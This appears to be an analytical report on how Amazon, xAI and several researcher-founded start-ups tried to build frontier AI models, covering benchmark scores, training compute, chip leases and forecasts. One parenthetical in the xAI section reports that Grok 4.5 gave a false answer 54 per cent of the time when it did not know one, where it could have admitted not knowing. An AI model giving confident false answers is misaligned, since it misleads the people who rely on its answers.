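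Amazon made a second deal of the same kind in August 2024, with more lasting results. It licensed the technology of Covariant, a robotics start-up, and hired its co-founder Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for his work on reinforcement learning. When Prasad decided to leave at the end of 2025, Jassy put Abbeel in charge of the team that builds the base models. In a memo to employees that Amazon published, Jassy placed that team, along with chips and quantum computing, under DeSantis. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years and had spent much of that time running its data centres and cloud services.

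In his memo, Jassy credits Prasad with twelve foundation models in two years, but DeSantis cut the range. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, Amazon stopped developing Premier, its image and video generators and the Omni model, and moved their researchers and scarce compute to a single new model. Amazon kept a few Nova products, including the small Nova 2 Lite. Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Lite (high)* (2026) listed that model's score on an intelligence index as 34.5 in early June. Claude Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis index at the time with 61.4, according to a ranking from MEO Advisors.

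### Ergo

Amazon released its new model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and anyone can download its weights. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, said Ergo was the first product of a model "production line" that Amazon had begun building about eleven months earlier (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). By comparison, Meta's new lab had taken nine months to produce Muse Spark.

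Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on twelve tests, three of them private. Amazon built the private tests from tasks in its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept them out of the training data. The table gives results for eight of the twelve tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 85.3 |
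| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 20.8 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 21.7 | 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 9.0 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 69.5 |

Amazon promotes Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo beat Kimi on all three private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. In coding, Kimi led on DeepSWE, ProgramBench and, by a wide margin, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot may have prepared its model more thoroughly for public tests, in which case the private ones are the fairer comparison. Or Amazon may have trained Ergo on work similar to its private tasks, even if it excluded the tasks themselves from the training data. A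 private test that belonged to neither company would help to distinguish between these explanations.

On AI SWE, Ergo beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index in early June. It lost to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released by the end of September. Ergo was therefore at least two months behind on that test, and probably no more than six, which is about the same range as Microsoft's "tight second". But frontier models had improved so quickly in those months that Ergo was still 20 points behind. It did worst on the longest tasks. On Ultra Long Horizon, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, three and a half times Ergo's score.

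Ergo was more competitive at office work, where some of the results come from independent leaderboards. It slightly outscored both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA. Its Elo rating on business projects from the Briefcase test was 1,615, ahead of Astra's 1,570 but behind Opus 5.5's 1,797. The 182-point gap between Ergo and Opus means that judges would prefer Opus's work about three times in four.

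The case for buying Ergo rests mainly on its price. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that it averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task on AI SWE, about a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost and 3.5 times as fast. Allowing for failures, that is $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and about $16.50 for Opus. A customer with automatic checks could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus:

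cost per task = 1.41 + (1 − 0.654) × 14.10 ≈ $6.29

This is less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and the final success rate should be at least as high. If a programmer has to read the code to find the failures, their time could easily cost more than the saving. Kimi already offered most of the same saving, at $1.58 per task, but took 50% longer.

Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He added that Amazon often builds its own version of a service that it also sells for other companies. Giving away Ergo's weights fits this approach because many customers will still pay AWS to run the model. The licence protects some of that business by requiring companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Amazon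 before they can sell Ergo as a hosted service.

### Trainium and who uses it

Amazon also designs its own AI processors, called Trainium. A Trainium2 chip performs up to 667 trillion operations a second, about a quarter as many as Nvidia's GB200, but has more than a third of the GB200's memory bandwidth. That balance suits reinforcement learning, in which models generate large amounts of text. The chips have to reread the model's active parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

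Anthropic wanted this more than any other customer. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing the chips, and expected it to use far more of them than Amazon needed for its own purposes, including Bedrock and Alexa. AWS was finishing three campuses with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity solely for Anthropic's training. The largest was to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to roughly 650,000 H100s, which was about xAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

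Anthropic's share has probably grown since. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic and to supply it with up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS over the next decade, and OpenAI has committed another $138 billion. Amazon's capital spending is therefore poor evidence of how hard it has tried to build its own frontier model.

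By a rough calculation, a model like Ergo would need little of this hardware. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, midway between the totals for Microsoft's two base models, pre-training took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A million Trainium2 chips running at 30 per cent of peak could perform these in about 18 hours. In practice, a run of that size would use far fewer chips, and experiments and reinforcement learning would add a great deal to the total. Amazon still had enough hardware to train a much larger model, but it was in buildings reserved for a customer.

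Owning the chip design also doesn't give Amazon's models an exclusive advantage. Amazon used a mix of processors, including Trainium, for the stages of Ergo's training that followed the base model. A new companion chip, Trainium3SR, lets Ergo produce up to 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 on the standard service. But DeSantis has said that Amazon will adapt its partners' models to the same chip (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

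### Whether Amazon wanted a frontier model

Amazon may have tried to build a frontier model and fallen short. The best evidence is that it missed both the date and the rank in its top-five target of early 2025. The Information also found that some people at Amazon worried about relying on other developers' models, which suggests that not everyone there had agreed to leave the frontier to Anthropic. Amazon then replaced the leadership and most of the product range within a year of Nova 2, which companies seldom do when a plan is working.

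Others think Amazon, which profits whenever Anthropic does, deliberately chose to build cheap models. Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included a $16.8 billion gain related to its Anthropic stake. Amazon has also advertised low prices at every launch since 2024, and for Nova 2 it published comparisons with small rival models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had decided "their play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side".

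The profit motive is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Google has pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic and still competes for the ECI record. Amazon would gain from having its own strong model, because SemiAnalysis points out that a cloud company's economics are very different when it owns the model instead of distributing someone else's. The Anthropic stake made failure less damaging for Amazon, much as the OpenAI licence did for Microsoft, but Amazon still had a reason to try to build a strong model.

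The 2025 target fits neither account perfectly. Amazon planned for fifth place at a lower price than its rivals, so it was not trying to lead, but it did want to be close to the frontier, and it missed even that goal. Most plausibly, it wanted a nearly frontier model without giving up much of the compute it could sell. Wood now speaks of "high ambition", and DeSantis said in June that he hoped to be in the conversation about leading models within a year, but these statements can't confirm the explanation because executives would say such things under either strategy.

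The number of chips Amazon gave its own researchers would be far better evidence. If the Nova team had several hundred thousand H100 equivalents in 2025, comparable to xAI, then Amazon made a serious attempt and used the chips badly. If it had a few tens of thousands, Amazon never made the attempt that its capital spending suggests. Amazon's next allocation will also be informative, because Abbeel's team now has a working training process and Trainium capacity is growing quickly. Amazon's product teams now let Kiro users select Ergo, but they would show more confidence in the model by making it the default for difficult work that they currently give to Claude.

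## xAI: a new company that bought computing power first

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had researchers, data centres and many customers when they began building frontier models. xAI had none of these, so it is the closest thing to a test of what money and compute can do for a newcomer. Its founding team was experienced, though. Most of Musk's eleven co-founders came from Google or DeepMind, and the others from OpenAI, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented Adam, for years the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. But the team started without the code, data and records of failed experiments that an established lab builds up.

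xAI came within three months of the frontier in July 2025, two years after Musk announced it. By the following spring its best model was far behind. It recovered to within two points of the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, and fell back again that autumn.

### A data centre in four months

At first xAI rented its chips, mostly from Oracle. Musk said in April 2024 that Grok-2 needed about 20,000 H100s and that its successor would need 100,000. To get that many in one place, xAI built its own data centre, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. According to the company, it had the first 100,000 H100s running after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Gas turbines on the site supplied much of the early electricity, so xAI didn't have to wait for a full grid connection, but the turbines led to complaints about pollution.

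Grok 3, announced in February 2025, was the first large model trained there. Outside estimates of its training compute range from 3 to 5 × 10^26 operations, well over ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, is 5 × 10^26. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Two hundred thousand chips could supply those hours in about 51 days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, however, they would perform only 3.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, so these figures are rough.

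The table shows how far behind xAI was at each release. The 2025 scores are on the ECI and the 2026 scores are on the Artificial Analysis index, so scores can't be compared across the two years.

| Model | Release | Score | Best score at the time | Lag by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 mini | February 2025 | 141.2 | o1, 142.7 | about 2.5 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.8 months |
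| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | about 2.5 months |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | about 2 months |

The earlier Grok-2 is harder to compare with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Grok-2* gives it an ECI of 131, one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out two months before it. That score may belong to the improved version that replaced the original in December 2024, by which time o1 was almost 12 points ahead. If it belongs to the original, xAI was level with the frontier in August 2024, before it had used Colossus.

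Grok 4 was as close to the frontier as the ECI can measure. In a later run of the index, it scored 147.4, a tenth of a point above OpenAI's o3. xAI had also advanced further than Google did in its own two years of catching up, since the record score rose by about 21 points between GPT-4 and o3-pro. OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, 29 days after Grok 4.

### How efficiently xAI used its compute

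Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes in passing that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "probably also inefficient for their size", meaning that training runs that large should have produced better models. Epoch's own data show the basis for this remark. The compute figures below are all estimates, and those for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
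|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 143.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |

xAI used seven or eight times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5 and got a slightly weaker model. Alibaba's Qwen3 came within two points of Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute, although makers of open-weight models may tune harder for benchmarks and may have learned from other companies' outputs.

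One explanation for the difference is that xAI had less know-how. It had run fewer experiments than OpenAI and made up for this with a very large final run. OpenAI could apply what it had learned from its many experiments to GPT-5's final run. Comparing only final runs leaves out the computing power used for those experiments, so it understates how much OpenAI used in total.

But very large runs were giving everyone poor returns at the time. Anthropic used four to five times as much compute for Claude Opus 4 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gained 1.4 points. OpenAI's very large model, GPT-4.5, disappointed so much that the company withdrew it from developers within five months, and Meta never released Behemoth. Grok 4's inefficiency therefore probably came partly from its size and partly from xAI's inexperience, but the public estimates are too rough to show how much each contributed.

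xAI showed that a newcomer could make up for a lot of missing know-how with extra chips, but an inefficient developer falls behind once it loses its lead in compute. xAI's Colossus was probably the largest AI cluster in the world in late 2024. By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI had access to about two and a half times as many H100 equivalents as xAI.

### Departures and the merger

In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American developers on several measures. xAI came second in compute, fourth in model quality and last overall. The forecaster called Grok 4 and its November update, Grok 4.1, "underwhelming". OpenAI had passed Grok 4's score in April 2025, so if xAI's best model in February 2026 was still no better than Grok 4, its lag by date had grown to about ten months.

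The company was also losing its co-founders. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. Ba and Tony Wu announced their departures within two days of each other in February 2026, and Business Insider reported in late March that the last of the eleven co-founders had left. xAI also laid off lower-level staff, including about 500 data labellers in September 2025. Musk wrote in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

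The founders' departures don't explain the slump well. Most of the founders were still at xAI when it released Grok 4.1, and the company's recovery began after they had all left. They may have left because the models were falling behind, or because of how Musk responded.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Bloomberg had reported in June 2025 that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. The merger gave xAI, which SpaceX now calls SpaceXAI, a parent with a profitable satellite business. This made it more like Google or Meta than a start-up, at least in its finances.

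### Cursor and the recovery

In May 2026 Grok 4.3 ranked 17th on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, for $60 billion in shares, more than four times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. The two companies introduced Grok 4.5 on July 8 (Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*). Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put the new model 16 points above Grok 4.3.

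Cursor's main contribution was probably data. Its tool sits between programmers and a model, so it can record what they ask for, what the model tries and which changes they keep. This is close to the data that reinforcement learning for coding needs. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay, credits this data for the strength of Grok 4.5, and 第一财经 found people in the industry who made the same connection.

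Grok 4.5 was also three times as large as its predecessor, with 1.5 trillion parameters, which makes it hard to say how much Cursor helped. On a test of factual knowledge, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 35 to 52 per cent. Programmers' sessions would hardly teach a model so many facts, so the larger base model must account for much of that gain. (It also guessed more. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a false one 54 per cent of the time instead of admitting it, up from 25 per cent.)

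Grok 4.5 fell from fourth place to seventh or lower within eight days. In that time, OpenAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot released three models with higher scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

The next model, Grok 4.6, came out on August 12. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task. On Artificial Analysis' private test of business projects, it needed about 53 steps per task, compared with 103 for Opus 5, though Opus 5 did the work better. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the gains to a longer supplementary training run, partly on text written by models, and to reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The team also had Grok 4.5 rewrite the example answers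 used for training and filtered out the bad ones. The five-point gain in five weeks came mostly from better methods, which xAI had seemed to lack a year earlier.

Grok 4.6 still trailed the leaders on harder tests. It matched them on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, by solving 88 per cent of the tasks. On version 3.0 it solved 26 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CursorBench, a test made by xAI's new sister company, but lost on DeepSWE by 66 per cent to 73.

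### Musk's forecasts and Grok 4.8

After Grok 4.6, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It took almost six weeks, and by then Meta had narrowly passed xAI with Muse Spark 1.3 and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning, weighted towards tasks that take many hours. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven tests in the paper's main table, but it beat Fable 5.1 on only three. It scored 38 per cent on the latest Terminal-Bench, compared with 58 per cent for Fable.

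Musk had lowered expectations a week before the release. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports his view that Grok 4.7 roughly matched Claude Opus 5 but not Opus 5's successor. He expected Grok 4.8, a 2.5-trillion-parameter model about to finish training, to be clearly better. He said Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything.

After Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, only OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 50, which left Grok 4.7 at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. Two months earlier, on an older version of the index, xAI had been two points behind. As with Meta, the new tests may explain part of the wider gap.

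On November 10 Musk wrote that Grok 4.8, still unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports his forecast that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission deserves more weight than the forecast, because he had reason to promote Grok 4.8. His record on Grok 5 is also poor, since he first promised it for the end of 2025 and then for early 2026.

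Even if the forecast is right, Grok 5 may not lead. It would pass Opus 5.5 in January or February 2027, when Opus 5.5 will be about four months old. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before Musk wrote.

All this happened while SpaceX was running the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, had 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment in September 2026. OpenAI had about twice that capacity at the end of 2025, spread over several sites. But by most standards xAI was no longer short of hardware, and it had enough to rent some out.

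### Renting chips to the leaders

*The Warring States Period* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent about 220,000 chips, and that Google's parent Alphabet pays $920 million a month for 110,000 newer ones. Together they pay $26 billion a year, more than fifty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that such rents make up over 95 per cent of SpaceXAI's revenue. The company's revenue from everything else would then be less than $1.4 billion a year, which seems too low if it includes advertising on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025.

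The simplest explanation for the deals is that the chips were idle. The older Grok models had few paying users, and a company needs far fewer chips to train one model than to serve a popular one. A commenter on the essay calculated that Alphabet's price is about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, four times the rate in a normal five-year contract. At that price, renting out spare chips is a sensible way to pay for the next training run.

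The price also gives some indication of how much the market values know-how. Anthropic can pay so much because customers pay more for Claude than they would for Grok, so Anthropic earns more from the same chip. But part of the premium must be for speed, since few other owners had hundreds of thousands of chips ready for immediate use.

The effect on xAI's chances of catching up depends on how much computing power it kept. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a gigawatt runs about 400,000 of the newer chips, so Colossus 2 had room for roughly 380,000 in September. Subtracting the 110,000 that Alphabet rents leaves 270,000, equivalent to some 670,000 H100s, and Anthropic rents some of those too. That left xAI with no more compute at Colossus 2 than it had owned in total at the end of 2025, in a year when its rivals' fleets were growing several-fold. xAI still produced Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so the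 shortage can't have been crippling. But xAI can't use the chips it rents out for its own experiments, and they help Anthropic and Google improve the models it is trying to match.

SpaceX would have to earn more than about $7.80 an hour from each of Anthropic's chips to do better by keeping them. At Grok's price of $6 per million output tokens, and ignoring revenue from input tokens, it would have to sell about 360 tokens a second from each chip around the clock. That is technically feasible, since DeepSeek reported about five times that rate per chip in 2025, though for a smaller model. SpaceX's difficulty is finding enough customers for Grok.

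## Start-ups founded by well-known researchers

Since 2023 several well-known AI researchers have left large labs and raised billions of dollars to build their own models. Like xAI, their start-ups began without customers or old code, but they had no founder rich enough to put 100,000 chips in one building within months. By the end of November 2026 none of the start-ups had released a model close to the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised the most of the four covered in detail below, hadn't released anything.

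### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until May 2024. A month after leaving, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. They promised to release nothing until they had built their only planned product, a safe AI far more capable than people.

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists three funding rounds for the company: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. These add up to $8 billion, but other sources give different totals. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total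 at $7 billion a month after the investment.

*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs. The Nvidia deal is meant to increase SSI's computing power tenfold within twelve months. FutureSearch still expects SSI to have only about 0.25 gigawatts at the end of 2028, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia invested after SSI let it see confidential research, which is the best outside evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also won a customer from a rival chipmaker, so it had a reason to invest even if the research was merely interesting.

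The company has about 50 employees. In June 2025 it reportedly turned down a takeover offer from Meta, and Gross then left for Meta's new lab. In the summer of 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model in August. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in SSI, then wrote that he had tried an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. People online concluded that the model was Sutskever's. By November 25 SSI had still published no model, product or paper.

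### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer, before it had a product. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on their own data. The lab soon lost several founders. Andrew Tulloch, to whom Meta had reportedly offered up to $1.5 billion, joined Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

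Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, on July 15, 2026. The lab trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, according to *Inkling* (2026). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly half of the outside estimates for GPT-4. Artificial Analysis, in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), gave it 41 points on its index, three more than the previous best American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the lab admitted Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as one for companies to adapt.

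Two weeks later the lab released Inkling-Small, which has less than a third as many parameters and scored 40 (Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026)). By October, it was scoring slightly higher than Inkling on harder tests. Since Inkling was a first large run, the lab was probably learning quickly and had probably wasted much of the compute it spent on that model.

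Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a second-generation model trained by reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The model solved 72.1 per cent of DeepSWE tasks, about the same as Amazon reported for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench Science it solved 5.7 per cent, against Amazon's figure of 61.2 per cent for Opus. The lab has evidently come close to the leaders on one kind of task it trained its model to do, but it remains far behind them on unfamiliar scientific work.

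The lab has also arranged for far more chips than it has used so far. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* describes an Nvidia deal for at least a gigawatt of new systems from early 2027 and a Google Cloud contract worth several billion dollars. A gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year at the normal contract price implied by the commenter's figures for SpaceX's leases, or six times the lab's 2025 funding round. To use the full gigawatt, Murati will need much more funding or revenue, or very generous terms from Nvidia.

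### Mistral

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two Meta researchers who had worked on the first Llama. It had raised about €2.8 billion by September 2025, when ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion round. Mistral was once closer to the leading labs. In February 2024 it claimed that its first Large model was second only to GPT-4 among models that any developer could pay to use.

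Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. At 30 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, and renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $23 million. Mistral released a preview on October 6, 2026, then trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

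On November 2, Raschka recorded a score of 26 for Large 4 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on that version, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

Mistral nevertheless calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, with 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0 and 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These two tests make up the coding quarter of the index, weighted 60 to 40, so Large 4 should score

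0.6 × 19.7 + 0.4 × 41 ≈ 28.2

on coding, whereas Raschka's figure is 18.9. The recorded score may therefore belong to the preview, or the testers may have set up the tests differently. With the higher coding result, the total would rise by a little over two points, to about 28. That would still leave Mistral 30 points behind Opus.

Mistral's claim to lead in coding didn't last long either. In early November Thinking Machines Lab reported FrontierCode scores of 25.4 per cent for Inkling 2 Small and 28.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Mistral had listed the DeepSeek model at 19.3 per cent, perhaps in an older version. Mistral did better in blind comparisons by the data company Surge. Graders preferred Large 4's code to that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 per cent of the time, but they preferred the code from Opus 5.5 to that of Large 4 78 per cent of the time.

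### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. The company first worked on coding agents and turned to open-weight frontier models in October 2025. FutureSearch puts its funding at about $4.6 billion and its staff at 230, up from 60 a year earlier. In 2026 it agreed to rent $6.3 billion of computing power from SpaceX and $1 billion from the cloud company Nebius (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The $7.3 billion total is more than it has raised, but either side can end the SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice.

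The lease costs $150 million a month. At the price per chip that Alphabet pays SpaceX, that would rent about 18,000 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. OpenAI had nearly forty times that capacity at the end of 2025.

Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, on October 16. Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company promoted Beam mainly for using few tokens per task because, by its own figures, the model trailed the best Chinese models on a test of terminal work. In Reflection's tests, Beam roughly matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July. It did much worse on harder tests, scoring about 3 per cent on both FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Mistral's comparison.

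### The scores side by side

The table compares each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index with the leader's at the time. The scores in the last two rows are assumed to be from version 5 of the index, which was in use when those models came out.

| Model | Date of score (2026) | Score | Leader at the time | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July | 41 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 4.1 |
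| Inkling | October | 25 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 4.3.2 |
| Inkling-Small | October | 26 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 4.3.2 |
| Beam | October | 30 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 4.3.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | November 2 | 26 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | 5.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 31 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | 5 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 20 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 5 |

Inkling's score fell 16 points between July and October, although the model itself did not change. Harder tests lowered every model's score, but Fable 5 lost only 10 points between versions 4.1 and 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index. The scores of Meta's models also fell further than the leaders' when the tests changed. A newcomer's first score on an established index probably overstates how well it compares with the leaders.

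### When a new lab might reach the frontier

In autumn 2026, FutureSearch forecast when six young labs would first have a frontier model. To qualify, a lab that releases its models must place one in the top five of a recognised index. If a lab doesn't release its models, credible reporting and independent experts must establish that it has a model of that class.

FutureSearch's forecasts are structured judgements rather than the output of a fitted trend. According to its published rationales, FutureSearch started with each lab's present position, such as Inkling's 25 points against 54 to 58 for the top five. It then adjusted for other challengers' difficulty catching up and for the chance that a larger company buys the lab first. These adjustments moved the forecast dates later.

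| Lab | Best-known founder | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile | Median compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
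| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, who left Google in 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.03 GW |

The range for SSI covers almost twelve years, so the nine-month spread among the first three medians is too small to be meaningful. FutureSearch's separate article on SSI gives June 2030, ten months earlier than the table. The later dates for the last three labs partly reflect their aims. Silver wants systems that learn from experience instead of human data, LeCun rejects language models as a route to human-level AI, and Dean's company aims to automate research. Any of the three labs could achieve its aim without ever appearing on an index of language models.

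The top-five rule is also strict because it counts models rather than developers. Even Google would have failed it when version 5 of the index came out in October, because its best model ranked sixth. FutureSearch gives SSI a 40 per cent chance of showing the public nothing through 2028, and without a release, outsiders may never agree on whether it has succeeded.

### What a frontier training run costs

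OpenAI and Anthropic were once start-ups founded by well-known researchers too, but they started when training was cheap. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 in a month on eight chips. Lambda, a cloud company, estimated that GPT-3 would have cost $4.6 million to train in 2020, the year before former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Sam Altman said GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025 was $490 million. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost grew by a factor of about 107 in five years:

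(490 / 4.6)^(1/5) ≈ 2.5 times a year

This is close to the 2.4 times a year that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the period since 2016. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* similarly put the cost of a frontier training run in late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion.

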